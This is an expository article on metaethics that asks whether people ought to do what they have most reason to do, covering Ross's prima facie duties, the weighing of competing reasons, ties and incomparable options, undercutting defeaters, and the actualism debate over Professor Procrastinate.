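# Reasons, Ought and Most Reason: How Normative Notions Are Connected

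## Reasons, oughts and the question of how they are connected

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral and other evaluative judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Over roughly the last half-century, metaethicists have come to rely heavily on the notion of a reason, something that counts in favour of an action, a belief or a feeling. Many of them think that what a person ought to do, an older notion, is simply what that person has most reason to do. Some go further and hold that reasons are the basic normative notion (that is, the basic notion concerning what one should do, think or feel), and that ought, value and the rest derive from them. Other philosophers dispute both claims. The dispute also affects deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, because logicians have to decide which notion to build on.

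Suppose that Nora has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon tomorrow, but would rather spend the afternoon at home watching television. Apart from the name, the case comes from Metz's doctoral thesis, *Reasons and Oughts* (2018). Metz supposes that the promise is a stronger reason to go than her wish to watch television is to stay home. If so, it seems clear that Nora ought to go, and that she is at fault if she does not.

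### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

The fact that Nora promised is a normative reason for her to go, because it counts in favour of going. Philosophers have found it hard to say much more about what a reason is. T. M. Scanlon, whose book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) did much to put reasons at the centre of ethics, reported that every attempt to explain the idea led him back to "counting in favour", and Derek Parfit said much the same. In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, Olson treats this as common ground among many philosophers whose views otherwise conflict, along with the claim that reasons are facts. Olson takes a traveller who calls a resort's pleasantness a reason to visit it to mean that the fact that the resort is pleasant is a reason.

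Most of these facts are ordinary and not themselves normative, such as the fact that someone has a headache or said certain words last week. The normative part is the relation between the fact, a person and something she might do, think or feel. If Olson has a headache, that is a reason for a friend to offer him an aspirin. If she offers one, that is a reason for him to feel grateful, and the fact that aspirin normally works is a reason for both of them to believe that the headache will soon ease. Reasons can also count against doing something, as heavy rain at noon would be a reason for Nora not to go out.

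People use the word "reason" in a different sense when they ask why Nora did what she did. Suppose that she stays at home after all. She says, "There was a film on," and that is her motivating reason, the consideration on which she acted. Her friend thinks she stayed in out of laziness. If he is right, her laziness is an explanatory reason, because it helps to explain why she stayed in, although she did not decide on that basis.

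A normative, motivating or explanatory reason need not be a reason of either other kind. Star, in *Introduction to Oxford Handbook of Reasons and Normativity*, describes a thief who takes a bag because she believes there is money in it, when in fact the bag is worthless. She has a motivating reason but no normative reason, and her greed explains the theft without justifying it. Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, adds a case in which the motivating reason does not explain the action. Someone hires candidate A on the ground that A has all the necessary skills, but candidate B is equally skilled, and an unnoticed bias against B settles the choice. Logins leaves open whether motivating and explanatory reasons are fundamentally two kinds, since the grounds on which people act usually help to explain their acts. The contrast with normative reasons is much less controversial, and the claim that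 people ought to do what they have most reason to do concerns only normative reasons.

### Ross and the broken promise

Nora's promise favours going, but it does not by itself settle whether she ought to go. Suppose that on her way she comes upon a road accident and can help the victims only by missing lunch. In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) imagined almost the same case, in which he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident, or bring relief to its victims, by breaking the promise. He was sure that he would be justified in breaking it, but he wanted to understand the promise's standing once he had broken it.

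Two simple theories were available to Ross. Kant, as Ross read him, held that duties such as promise-keeping may never be broken to relieve distress, which gives the wrong answer about the accident. G. E. Moore held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Against Moore, Ross supposed that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he has promised nothing. If everything else is equal, Moore's theory makes it a duty to help B. Ross thought that on reflection nobody would find this self-evident, and that only a much greater difference in value would justify breaking the promise.

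Ross proposed that the promise and the victims' distress each give rise to what he called a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of some kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it were of no other morally significant kind. He listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others, but did not claim that the list was complete. A single act can fall under several of these headings, and so be prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another. Whether it is a person's actual duty depends on its whole nature. Ross called an attribute "parti-resultant" if an act has it through one component of its nature, and "toti-resultant" if the act has it through its whole nature.

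The best evidence for the distinction is how people respond after breaking a promise for a stronger reason. Ross observed that people who break a promise to relieve someone's distress still recognise a prima facie duty to keep it. They feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and think they should make it up to the other person somehow. Good manners alone don't seem to explain this, because Nora would owe her friend no amends if she had never promised. The simplest explanation is that the promise still counted when she broke it.

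Ross apologised for the label "prima facie duty". "Prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, when he meant an objective feature of the situation, and "duty" wrongly suggests a special sort of duty. Philosophers now usually speak of a pro tanto reason, which has some weight but which other reasons can outweigh. Star notes that one can recast Ross's discussion as one about moral reasons, but the newer vocabulary applies more widely. Ross thought it a stubborn fact that people are not ordinarily aware of any duty to get pleasure for themselves, whereas few would hesitate to call Nora's enjoyment of the television a reason, if a weak one, for her to stay in.

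Ross also compared prima facie duties with forces in physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move towards another body, but its actual movement depends on all the forces on it. He warned that the likeness is limited, because a force acts causally and a prima facie duty does not. He also thought that no general principle leads from the separate tendencies to a verdict about one's actual duty. He compared reaching that verdict to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody does by deduction from a list of its good and bad qualities. He held that the general principles of duty are self-evident, but that verdicts on particular cases are only probable opinion.

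### Which ought

The all-things-considered ought takes every reason into account. Broome, in *Practical reason*, also calls it the "final" ought and distinguishes it from what morality in particular requires. He counts morality, prudence and the law among the sources of reasons, and people often use "ought" with only one of these sources in mind. Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, gives the example of an employee who gets a pay rise and seems to have most moral reason to give the extra money to effective charities but most self-interested reason to spend it on luxuries. We can consistently say that he morally ought to give it away and prudentially ought to spend it, but what he finally ought to do depends on all his reasons together.

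Some uses of "ought" have nothing to do with anyone's reasons for acting. "Her friend ought to be at the restaurant by now" may be just a prediction, which doesn't imply that the friend is at fault if he is late. Another use concerns how things should be rather than what a particular person should do. Broome (2015), in *Reason Versus Ought*, gives the example of lights that ought to come on at dusk, though nobody thinks the lights have an obligation. By contrast, when Caroline ought to visit the bank, the ought belongs to her. Oughts that belong to people can conflict in a way that impersonal ones cannot. Broome imagines two people, Alf and Beth, competing to pick up litter. Perhaps Alf ought to beat Beth, while Beth ought to match or beat Alf's total. Yet nobody would say that it both ought and ought not to be the case that Alf collects more.

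"Ought" is also ambiguous about what the person knows. Logins distinguishes an objective ought, which ranks actions by what is best given all the facts, from a subjective ought, which ranks them by what one can expect to be best on one's evidence. If Nora's friend has fallen ill and cancelled in a message that Nora has not seen, Nora objectively ought to stay at home but subjectively ought to set out. Reasons divide in much the same way. Fogal points out in *Reasons, Reason, and Context* that if someone has undetected skin cancer, the cancer is a reason for her to see a doctor, but she could not take it into account and is not irrational if she stays away. Broome makes a similar point about someone who intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin. She is just as rational if the glass holds petrol, provided that nothing in her mind registers the difference, though what she ought to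 do may well differ. Anyone who links reasons to oughts has to use the same sense of both. Otherwise the unseen message would look like a counterexample, when it shows only that "ought" has two senses.

Requirement and permission are verdicts too, alongside ought. Saying that a person is required to do something, or must do it, is stronger than saying that she ought to do it. An act is permissible, meaning she may do it, when she is not required to refrain from it.

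### "A reason" and "reason"

"Reason" can be a count noun, like "dog", or a mass noun, like "water". Nora can have one reason to go to lunch, or four. She can also have some reason to go, or little, or a great deal. Fogal tests the difference with "much" and "many". One can say that there is reason to lie but not much, or that there are reasons to lie but not many, but the two words can't be swapped. Only the normative sense of "reason" has both forms. A crop failure may have several reasons, but nobody says that there is much reason why the crops failed.

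"Reason" is a mass noun in "most reason", so having most reason to go is different from having the most reasons to go. Nora might have five reasons for staying in and only one for going, and still have more reason to go. On Fogal's account, a reason's weight is a matter of how much reason it is responsible for.

Fogal explains what a reason is in terms of reason, by comparison with other nouns that can be used in both ways. A light is a thing that gives light, and a pleasure is a thing that gives pleasure. One could hardly tell a person blind from birth what lights are without mentioning light, but telling her that light is what lights emit would not help her. By the same pattern, a reason is a fact that helps to explain why there is reason to do something. Broome draws the same distinction with the example of Caroline, who needs a loan. The fact that she needs a loan is a reason, and what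 there is reason for is her visiting the bank.

Broome thinks that distinguishing the count noun "a reason" from the mass noun "reason" removes the circularity that Scanlon ran into. Defining a reason as whatever provides a reason is circular, but defining it as whatever provides reason is not, because the mass noun refers to something else. That need not be any peculiar stuff. Broome takes "there is reason to avoid that restaurant" to be merely how English speakers ascribe a certain property to avoiding it, for lack of a suitable adjective. "Reasonable" is unsuitable because there may be some reason to avoid the restaurant but stronger reason not to.

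Fogal grants that an argument from family resemblance is not conclusive, and Watkins (2025), in *"Reason" En Masse*, answers with nouns that behave differently. The crime in Los Angeles consists of particular crimes, and the detail in the Mona Lisa consists of particular details. Perhaps the reason that someone has to go to the dentist likewise consists of her individual reasons to go, in which case the individual reasons are more basic after all. But to make sense of comparisons such as "more reason to go than to stay", Watkins has to give up the idea that reasons are facts and can be counted, which is a major concession. The grammar alone does not settle the order of explanation, but it does mean that anyone who calls reasons basic has to say which of the two notions they mean.

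### The principle and three questions about it

According to the ought-most-reason principle, a person ought to do an act, in the final sense of "ought", if and only if she has most reason to do it, meaning more reason than she has to do any of the alternatives. Nora has more reason to keep her lunch date than to do anything else, so she ought to keep it.

Philosophers often write "conclusive reason" or "sufficient reason" instead of "most reason", but Broome shows that these terms implicitly refer to ought. Evidence can be conclusive for manslaughter without being conclusive for murder, and reason must likewise be conclusive for something. The only candidate is that the person ought to do the act, so saying that people ought to do what they have conclusive reason to do is almost empty. Authors also disagree about what "sufficient" reason has to suffice for. If Nora had exactly as much reason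 to go as to stay, Parfit would say that she had sufficient reason for each, meaning enough to make it permissible. John Skorupski, another leading writer on reasons, would say that she had sufficient reason for neither, because he means enough reason to make an act what she ought to do. "Most reason" compares amounts of reason without mentioning ought, so it is not trivial to say that people ought to do what they have most reason to do.

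The claim is only that two things go together. People who accept it can still disagree about why it holds, and Broome separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

The first question is whether people ought to do something if and only if they have most reason to do it. Star reports that David McNaughton and Piers Rawling argue against this principle, though it looks plausible. Metz begins from the well-known difficulty that a person may have by far the strongest reason to give half their income to the starving, yet many would deny that they ought to.

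Even if what people ought to do always matched what they have most reason to do, it would remain open whether one explains the other. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, but these are still two properties. Ross uses this example to discuss a different pair, right acts and acts with the best consequences. If someone asks why Nora ought to go, "because she has more reason to go than to stay" sounds like an answer, whereas explaining that she has more reason to go "because she ought to" seems to reverse the order of explanation. Broome thinks our ordinary concepts work this way when competing reasons settle the matter.

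He also describes a case in which ought seems to explain most reason, rather than the reverse. Evidentialists hold that people ought never to have contradictory beliefs, whatever good might come of having them. Suppose that holding a particular contradictory pair would do great good. On the evidentialist view, the rule against contradictory beliefs directly makes it the case that one ought not to hold them, without any weighing of reasons. One can say loosely that one also has most reason not to hold them, but if so, this seems to be only because one ought not to. Ought and most reason then coincide, but ought explains most reason. The case will not persuade anyone who thinks that the rule is itself just one weighty reason among others. Still, it is enough to show that the coincidence of ought and most reason does not settle what explains what.

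The remaining question is whether for Nora to be under this ought simply is for her to have most reason to go. Philosophers who want to reduce ought to reasons tend to say yes. But that answer is in tension with the explanatory claim, since a fact does not ordinarily explain itself. If having most reason to go makes it the case that Nora ought to go, these seem to be two facts. Broome counts this against the identity, though not as a refutation. He allows that philosophers may give words technical meanings, but thinks they need some reason to depart from the ordinary ones, and he finds none here. A defender of the identity can reply that "because" sometimes introduces an account of what a thing is, as when someone says that a figure is a square because it has four equal sides and four right angles. If the "because" in Nora's case is of that sort, ordinary usage does not count against the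 identity.

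## How competing reasons add up to most reason

The ought-most-reason principle assumes that there can be more reason for one act than for another. Philosophers usually explain this with a pair of scales. The reasons for an act go in one pan and the reasons against it in the other, and the heavier pan sinks. This is clear enough when Nora only has to decide whether to go to lunch. When someone has three or more options, the scales can be read in two ways, which can give different results.

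### Two readings of "most reason"

On the single-act reading, someone has most reason to do an act when the reasons for it outweigh those against it. Metz (2019), in *How to be a deontic buck-passer*, presents this as part of the standard account of ought, then rejects that account. On the comparative reading, someone has most reason to do an act when the balance of reasons in its favour is greater than that of any alternative. Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, picture a separate scale for each option, with the reasons as marbles in its pans. A person has most reason to take the option whose scale tips furthest towards the reasons for it.

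Suppose Nora's friend cancels the lunch, and she has time for only one of three other things. The numbers are invented and are meant only to compare the strengths of her reasons.

| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive to the coast | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B: visit her sister | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C: paint the kitchen | 3 | 5 | −2 |

On the single-act reading, Nora has most reason to drive to the coast, because the reasons for going outweigh the reasons against, 10 to 4. She also has most reason to visit her sister, because the reasons for that outweigh the reasons against, 8 to 1. If people ought to do what they have most reason to do, she ought to do both, though she has time for only one. On the comparative reading, she has most reason to visit her sister, because that option has the highest balance of reasons, 7. Counting only the reasons in favour would not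 help, because it would favour the coast while ignoring the reasons against that trip.

The single-act reading also goes wrong when every option is bad. Suppose a patient can have a treatment with 2 units of reason for it and 5 against, or one with 1 for and 6 against, and doing nothing would be worse than either. The single-act reading implies that he doesn't have most reason to do any of these things, but surely he has most reason to take the first treatment, as the comparative reading implies.

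The difference is easy to overlook because both readings give the same result when the choice is between doing something and not doing it, provided that whatever counts against doing it counts equally for not doing it. If Nora has 10 units of reason to go to lunch and 4 against, then she has 4 units of reason to stay away and 10 against, so she has most reason to go on both readings. Metz says that someone has "sufficient reason" for an act if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, and "greater reason" if there is more net reason for it than for the alternatives. Metz ties ought to greater reason. The ought-most-reason principle is plausible only if "most reason" has this comparative sense.

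### Decisive and sufficient reason

Philosophers call a person's reasons for an act decisive, or conclusive, if they are strong enough to make it what the person ought to do. Nora has decisive reason to visit her sister, given the ought-most-reason principle.

"Sufficient" is more troublesome, because Metz's definition differs from both Parfit's and Skorupski's. Suppose that Nora could also walk in the hills, with 7 units of reason for it and none against, so that the walk ties with visiting her sister. Parfit and Metz would agree that Nora has sufficient reason for both the visit and the walk, but on Metz's definition she also has sufficient reason to drive to the coast, because Metz assesses each act on its own. Readers therefore need to find out which definition a writer is using when the writer claims that someone has sufficient reason to do something.

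### Ties and options that cannot be ranked

When the visit and the walk tie, there is nothing Nora has most reason to do. Nair and Horty's *The Logic of Reasons* (2014) gives a purer example of a tie. You have accidentally promised to have a private dinner tonight with each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. The promises are of the same kind, so you can compare them, but neither is stronger.

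They contrast this with a story from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a student felt he ought to leave home and join the Free French, out of patriotism and to avenge his brother, but also felt he ought to stay and look after his mother. The reasons seem to come from such different sources that nobody could say which was stronger, or that they were equally strong.

Slightly improving one option helps to distinguish the two cases. If one of the twins also offered you a lift home, that would settle the matter. But if the Free French offered the student slightly better rations, he would be no nearer to a decision. If his reasons had been exactly equal, any small addition to one side should have settled the matter for him too.

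The student's case is a problem for taking the weights literally, because of any two weights, either one is heavier or they are equal. Nair points out in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* that if each reason has a single number as its strength, all reasons are comparable. One solution is to give each reason a set of numbers. If the student's reason to fight could have any strength from 5 to 9, and his reason to stay any strength from 4 to 10, neither is definitely stronger, and strengthening one slightly doesn't change that. Ruth Chang has proposed instead that two options can be "on a par", which Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), describes as a fourth way for things to compare, besides being better, worse or equal.

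All these accounts imply that the student does not have most reason to do either thing, so the ought-most-reason principle does not tell him which to do. It can still rule out other options. For example, you have more reason to dine with one of the twins than to stay home and disappoint both.

Tied reasons for belief work differently from tied reasons for action. Nair and Horty imagine that two equally reliable friends are having lunch together and text you at the same moment, each naming a different restaurant, and that your phone then dies. It would be sensible to pick one restaurant and go there, but odd to pick one and believe that your friends are there.

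### Reasons against an act

The table lists reasons against each option, but some philosophers think that a reason against an act is really a reason for something else. On one version, it is a reason for each of the alternatives. The 4 units against driving to the coast would then count in favour of visiting Nora's sister and of painting the kitchen. If every reason against an act is treated this way, the totals are 16 for the coast (10 + 1 + 5), 17 for her sister (8 + 4 + 5) and 8 for the kitchen (3 + 4 + 1). The gaps between the options stay the same, so she still has most reason to visit her sister.

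This works only if each reason against an act counts at full strength in favour of every alternative. Metz finds that hard to believe. Dreadful reviews are a reason not to see a play, but they don't seem to be a reason to play golf. Metz also reports Snedegar's objection that an alternative may do worse by the same standard that counts against the original act. The bad reviews of one play are hardly a reason to see another play with even worse reviews. Yet if a reason against an act favours only some of the alternatives, the verdict can change. For example, if the 5 units against painting the kitchen counted in favour of the coast but not of her sister, the coast would win by 16 to 12.

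It is more natural to say that a reason against an act is a reason for not doing it, as the bad reviews are surely a reason for not going to the play. Metz resists this too. If refusing a drug would show steely resolve, that is a reason to refrain from taking it, whereas if the drug is addictive, that is a reason against taking it. Metz thinks that the first fact supports an omission and the second undermines an act, and that the two can differ in strength. An addict finds it easy to take the drug and hard to refrain, and how hard something is may affect how strong one's reasons for doing it are. These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because an opponent can say that both facts favour the same choice and differ only in why they favour it.

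This view has a further difficulty when there are several options. "Not driving to the coast" isn't on Nora's list. She can avoid driving there only by doing one of the other things, so a reason for not driving has to carry over somehow to the visit and the painting. Thomas Schmidt argues that the view gives the right verdicts only if one adds two principles about how reasons transfer in this way. *How should we understand the balancing view of ought?* (2025) raises five problems for Schmidt's proposal and defends a simpler one, on which a reason against an act bears on that act with negative weight. The last column of the table works this way and needs no transfer principles.

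Patricia Greenspan, whose view Metz discusses, thinks that reasons for an act and reasons against it have different roles. A reason against an act tends to rule it out, and someone who knowingly acts against it without strong enough opposing reasons is irrational. A reason for an act makes it eligible and can answer criticism of it, without requiring anyone to do it. This is close to the distinction between requiring and justifying strength. If Greenspan is right, subtracting 4 from 10 hides an important difference in what the two numbers measure. Metz objects that many reasons have nothing to do with criticism. If a 12-year-old Laphroaig is tastier than an 8-year-old Glenkinchie, you have stronger reason to drink the Laphroaig because it tastes better, not because you could defend your choice.

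### Why strengths do not simply add

The table also depends on the assumption that Nora's reasons for each option have a total. Sometimes the total seems to be a simple sum. In Nair's main example, a cinema and a restaurant are across a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor the meal alone would be worth the toll, but the two together are. If the toll has strength 25, the film 20 and the meal 15, addition gives the right answer, since 35 is more than 25. Portmore makes the same point about commuting, where meeting one student might not justify losing an hour's work but meeting five would. Nair and Horty regard such cases as the strongest argument for treating reasons as having weights. If reasons had only a rank order, the toll would rank above the film and above the meal, and the ranking would not explain how the two could defeat it together.

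Adding up reasons goes wrong when one consideration appears under several descriptions. In *Explaining Normative Reasons*, Fogal and Risberg imagine Candice looking through a window into a room full of smoke. We could give as her reason to believe there is a fire that she sees smoke, that there is smoke in the room, or that smoke is a sign of fire. But it would be absurd to say that she has three reasons, or that if each fact had a strength of 5, their strengths would add up to 15. John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor use a similar case against the weighing picture. If you like red things, an item's being red is a reason to buy it, and so is its being bright red, but together they don't give you twice as much reason.

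Tucker replies that the weights of physical objects don't add up in that way either. Adding a phone's weight to its processor's weight would count the processor twice. We can add the weights only of things that don't overlap, and red and bright red overlap. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it is harder to tell whether two reasons overlap than whether two physical objects do.

Maguire and Snedegar try to supply a test by distinguishing load-bearing reasons, which contribute weight, from derivative reasons, which are reasons only because of their relation to load-bearing ones. Suppose that pressing a button will give Bill two equally effective vaccines against the same disease, and that getting both is no better or worse for him than getting one. The fact that the button delivers the first vaccine is a reason to press it, and so is the fact that it delivers the second, but both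 reasons are derivative. The load-bearing reason is that pressing the button vaccinates Bill, so only that reason is weighed.

A fact can also count twice in favour of an action. The fact that a shop sells doughnuts may be a reason to go there both because you would enjoy one and because you promised your mother one. If she tells you she no longer wants hers, the second contribution disappears but the first remains. Maguire and Snedegar conclude that the fact is a derivative reason resting on two load-bearing ones.

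Which reasons count toward the total depends on one's moral theory. If giving a dog a treat will make her happy, one theorist may count the fact that she will be happy, while a utilitarian may count the fact that some sentient creature will be happy. Those who explain reasons by the value of what an act promotes have a further problem, because values overlap too. If the dog is very happy, then she is happy and someone is happy, but these are not three separate goods. Maguire and Snedegar think that theories of value need a notion of basic value anyway, so solving this problem may not require these theorists to add anything new.

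### When reasons combine to less than either

A second problem for adding strengths comes from an example of Horty's that Nair adapts. If you are thinking of going for a run, heat would be a reason not to, and so would rain, but hot weather with rain may be more pleasant than either alone. Suppose that your reason to run has strength 4, and that the reasons against running have strength 6 for heat alone and 5 for rain alone. Then you ought to stay in on a hot, dry day or a cool, wet one. But if heat and rain together have strength 3, rather than the 11 that addition gives, you ought to run when it is both hot and wet.

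Reasons for belief can combine even more strangely. In Nair's example, John and Bill avoid each other, and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to this week's party. Suppose that in 100 comparable weeks John would come alone in 20, Bill alone in 20, both in 1 and neither in 59. Before you learn whether either is coming, the chance that exactly one will come is 40 per cent. Learning that John is coming raises it to about 95 per cent, as does learning that Bill is coming. Learning that both are coming reduces it to zero. So each fact on its own is an excellent reason to believe that exactly one will come, but the two together refute that belief. No rule that uses only the strengths of the separate reasons could predict this.

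Nair's solution is to add up only non-derivative reasons. Rain is a reason not to run only because of something else, perhaps the unpleasantness of being out in it, and on this approach one should weigh that instead. Similarly, in the party case, John's coming supports the belief that exactly one of John and Bill will come only because it supports the more specific belief that John will come without Bill. The approach also predicts, plausibly, that if the film and the meal across the bridge were at the same time, the reasons to cross would not add up, because they derive from two ends that you can't both achieve.

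The restriction also excludes the original toll case. The film is fundamentally a reason to watch it, and the restaurant is fundamentally a reason to eat there, so both are only derivative reasons to cross the bridge. A principle that adds only non-derivative reasons for the same act therefore has nothing to add in the case that made addition attractive. Nair is optimistic about finding a principle that adds reasons for different acts, but does not claim to have a complete theory. The same-time case suggests that the acts must at least be compatible.

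### Facts that cancel or weaken a reason

Reasons also interact without competing. Suppose Nora's friend releases her from her promise. The release cancels the promise, so it is no longer true that she ought to go, and she owes him nothing. When there is a road accident, she ought not to go because the accident outweighs the promise. But the promise still counts, so she owes her friend an apology or some amends.

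The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction about reasons for belief. One reason can rebut another by being a stronger reason for a conflicting conclusion, or undercut it by removing it from consideration. In Nair and Horty's example of undercutting, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable on the subject. Rachael has given you no reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird, but you no longer have much reason to think that he is.

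They treat a practical example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in the same way. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised his wife that he will consider only the boy's interests. The promise excludes some of the other reasons, such as Colin's worry that sending his son there would weaken his support for public education, but doesn't itself count for or against the school.

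A fact may also weaken a reason without removing it. If Eric says that Tweety is a bird and Susan denies it, learning that Eric has poor eyesight may make his testimony count for less than hers, but it still counts for something. If you learn instead that Susan's eyesight is especially good, you should trust her over Eric, although his testimony is as strong as before.

Portmore also mentions the possibility that reasons of health always override reasons of work, so that even the weakest reason to see a dentist would defeat the strongest reason to finish a project. If any reasons are related in this way, a finite number cannot represent the strength of the higher-ranking one, because enough lower-ranking reasons would together exceed it.

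### Objections to the weighing picture

Nair and Horty conclude that weighing alone cannot explain how reasons support what they do. Their clearest examples are undercutting and weakening, but they also object that people have to settle some questions before others. Suppose that on your way to lunch with Emma you find Max drowning in a canal. You need to weigh the rescue against the lunch only if you can't do both. Your belief about whether you can may itself rest on conflicting reasons, such as evidence about the available transport, and you have to weigh those first. It would be wishful thinking to decide that you ought to do both and then infer that you can.

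A defender can answer that the scales describe what makes an act permissible or required, and are not a method for making decisions. Tucker takes this view, and thinks that people rarely need to weigh reasons deliberately. Whether there is time for both acts doesn't depend on the order of your thoughts, so that order makes no difference to what you objectively ought to do. Nair and Horty's point still applies to what you subjectively ought to do, since your evidence determines which options you should treat as conflicting, but there it shows only that some weighing has to come before the rest.

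The usual reply about undercutting is that the scales represent only the last stage of weighing. Maguire and Snedegar allow that some facts determine whether others are reasons at all, or how strong they are, and they put a marble in the pan only after such facts have had their effect. Tucker adds that physical weight also varies with the surroundings, since the same object weighs less in space than in a living room. Fogal and Risberg prefer to compare reasons with forces, because it is easy to distinguish a force that is opposed from one that has become weaker. Tucker answers that the weight of an object on a pan is a force, so the two comparisons lead to the same account of how reasons interact.

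These replies show that one can consistently combine weighing with undercutting. But weighing is still not a complete account of how reasons work, because it cannot explain why Rachael's remark should deprive Eric's of its force. Explaining that requires a separate theory, and philosophers disagree about what it should contain. Pollock held that a weaker reason cannot undercut a stronger one, so if Rachael is less reliable than Eric, her word would not be enough to discredit his. Horty, whose theory uses default rules, thinks her word could be enough.

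Tucker takes most seriously the objection that the strengths of reasons may not add up as weights do. Tucker believes that every alleged counterexample so far can be answered, but has a fallback in case a better one appears, which is to keep the model of reasons on scales without assuming that their strengths add. This would be enough for the ought-most-reason principle, which requires only that the total reason for each option can be compared with the totals for the others. However, someone could then know every relevant reason, and how strong each would be by itself, and still be unable to calculate what they have most reason to do. Ross would probably have accepted this, since he compared reaching a verdict about one's duty to judging a poem.

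## Whether people ought to do exactly what they have most reason to do

Suppose a person's reasons combine, by addition or in some less regular way, to give her more reason for one option than for any other. Many philosophers think it obvious that she ought to take that option. In *Opting for the Best*, Portmore says that a closely related principle, that people ought to do whatever is best in terms of what ultimately matters, is perhaps the least controversial principle about action. But the argument that people ought to do what they have most reason to do has several steps, and philosophers have disputed most of them.

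### The argument from deliberation

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When someone deliberates about what to do, she has a single question to answer, namely what she ought to do.
2. Her reasons for and against her options determine the answer.
3. Where those reasons conflict, the answer is the option that they support most strongly overall.

So a person ought to do an act if and only if she has most reason to do it.

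Philosophers widely accept that deliberation has a single question, as Risberg (2023) shows in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, although he rejects the idea. Jacob Ross (a contemporary philosopher, not W. D. Ross) holds that we ask what we ought to do so that we can form an intention, and not just out of curiosity. Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting write that in deliberation "we ask ourselves a single question". Nora, for example, can't both go to lunch and stay at home, so if she concluded only that she had some reason to do each, she would still have to decide.

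The usual notion of a reason almost implies that reasons determine what we ought to do. Snedegar (2019), in *Competing Reasons*, calls pro tanto reasons contributory because they contribute to determining what we ought to do. Portmore goes further and defines a reason for an act as a fact that will make it what one ought to do unless something defeats its force. If Portmore will need a root canal later unless a dentist treats his cavity now, that fact is a reason to have it treated now, because he ought to do so unless some other fact gets in the way. On this definition, it would be very strange if the undefeated reasons favoured an act he ought not to do. But the definition is not neutral, since philosophers who believe in absolute rules, which apply without any weighing, will say that some oughts come from something other than reasons.

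Some facts also bear on what a person ought to do without being reasons. Portmore's example is the fact that you can touch your nose. This fact doesn't count in favour of touching your nose, but if you were paralysed, it would be false that you ought to touch it, however much good that would do. This is compatible with the principle if acts you can't do aren't among your options.

There is also more direct evidence. It sounds incoherent to tell someone, "All things considered, you have most reason to go, but you ought to stay at home." The remark makes sense if half of it is about morality or self-interest alone, but if the speaker insists that both halves take everything into account, it is hard to know what he means. Portmore treats "you ought to do it" and "you have most reason to do it" as equivalent.

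The evidence is good but limited. "Most reason" is a phrase used more by philosophers than in everyday speech, so theory may influence people's sense of what sounds odd. It also doesn't sound odd to say that someone has most reason to give away half his income but doesn't have to, although that may show only that "ought" is weaker than "must".

### Ties

In the case of the identical twins, you don't have most reason to dine with either, so the principle implies that there is no particular twin you ought to dine with. That seems right, since nobody could fault you for choosing one over the other. But surely you ought to dine with one of them rather than stay at home. This may look like a case where you ought to do something that you don't have most reason to do.

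The twins case isn't a counterexample if "dining with one of the twins" is itself an option. In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Reasons*, Portmore (2016) counts less specific acts as options. Baking a pie and baking a pumpkin pie are both options, for example, although the second includes the first. Two options are alternatives only if you can't do both. Staying at home is an alternative to dining with one of the twins, but dining with the first twin isn't, because it is a way of dining with one of them. You have more reason to dine with one of the twins than to do any of the alternatives, so the principle correctly implies that you ought to.

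In a stranger case, there is no option you have most reason to choose. Portmore imagines that you can think of any number, however large, and that God will give you and your loved ones that many days in heaven. Whatever number you think of, you had more reason to think of a larger one. He accepts that whatever you do, you will lack sufficient reason to do it. This result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that what you ought to do differs from what you have most reason to do, because it is equally hard to name a number that you ought to think of.

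### Professor Procrastinate

Treating "dining with one of the twins" as an option causes no problem, because both ways of doing it are equally good. Problems arise when one way of doing something is the best option and another is the worst.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, made famous by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites him to review a book. He is able to write the review, but if he accepted he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who will do the job. Suppose that accepting and writing the review has a value of 10, declining 4, and accepting without writing it 0. Ought he to accept?

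*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives the general form of these cases. Someone could do a thing well, do it badly or not do it. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly worst, but she would in fact do it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of a guest who could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but who would freely choose to get drunk and ruin it.

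Actualists hold that what a person would freely do later affects what she ought to do now. If the professor accepts, the result will be worth 0, and if he declines, it will be worth 4, so actualists say he ought to decline. Possibilists deny that his future failings affect what he ought to do now. They say he ought to accept, because he could accept and write, and that would be best. *Probabilism* develops another view for people who think that free action requires an open future.

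Actualism fits the advice that a well-informed friend would give. A friend who knew that the professor would never write the review would be irresponsible to urge him to accept. A possibilist can reply that we should sometimes advise people to do something other than what they ought to do. Possibilism fits the thought that people can't escape obligations by being lazy. The professor could write the review, so "I wasn't going to bother" would be a poor excuse for turning it down. Timmerman describes a hybrid view that tries to respect both thoughts by adding a separate practical ought. What a person ought to do in this sense depends partly on her shortcomings, and it can be something wrong that she does now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

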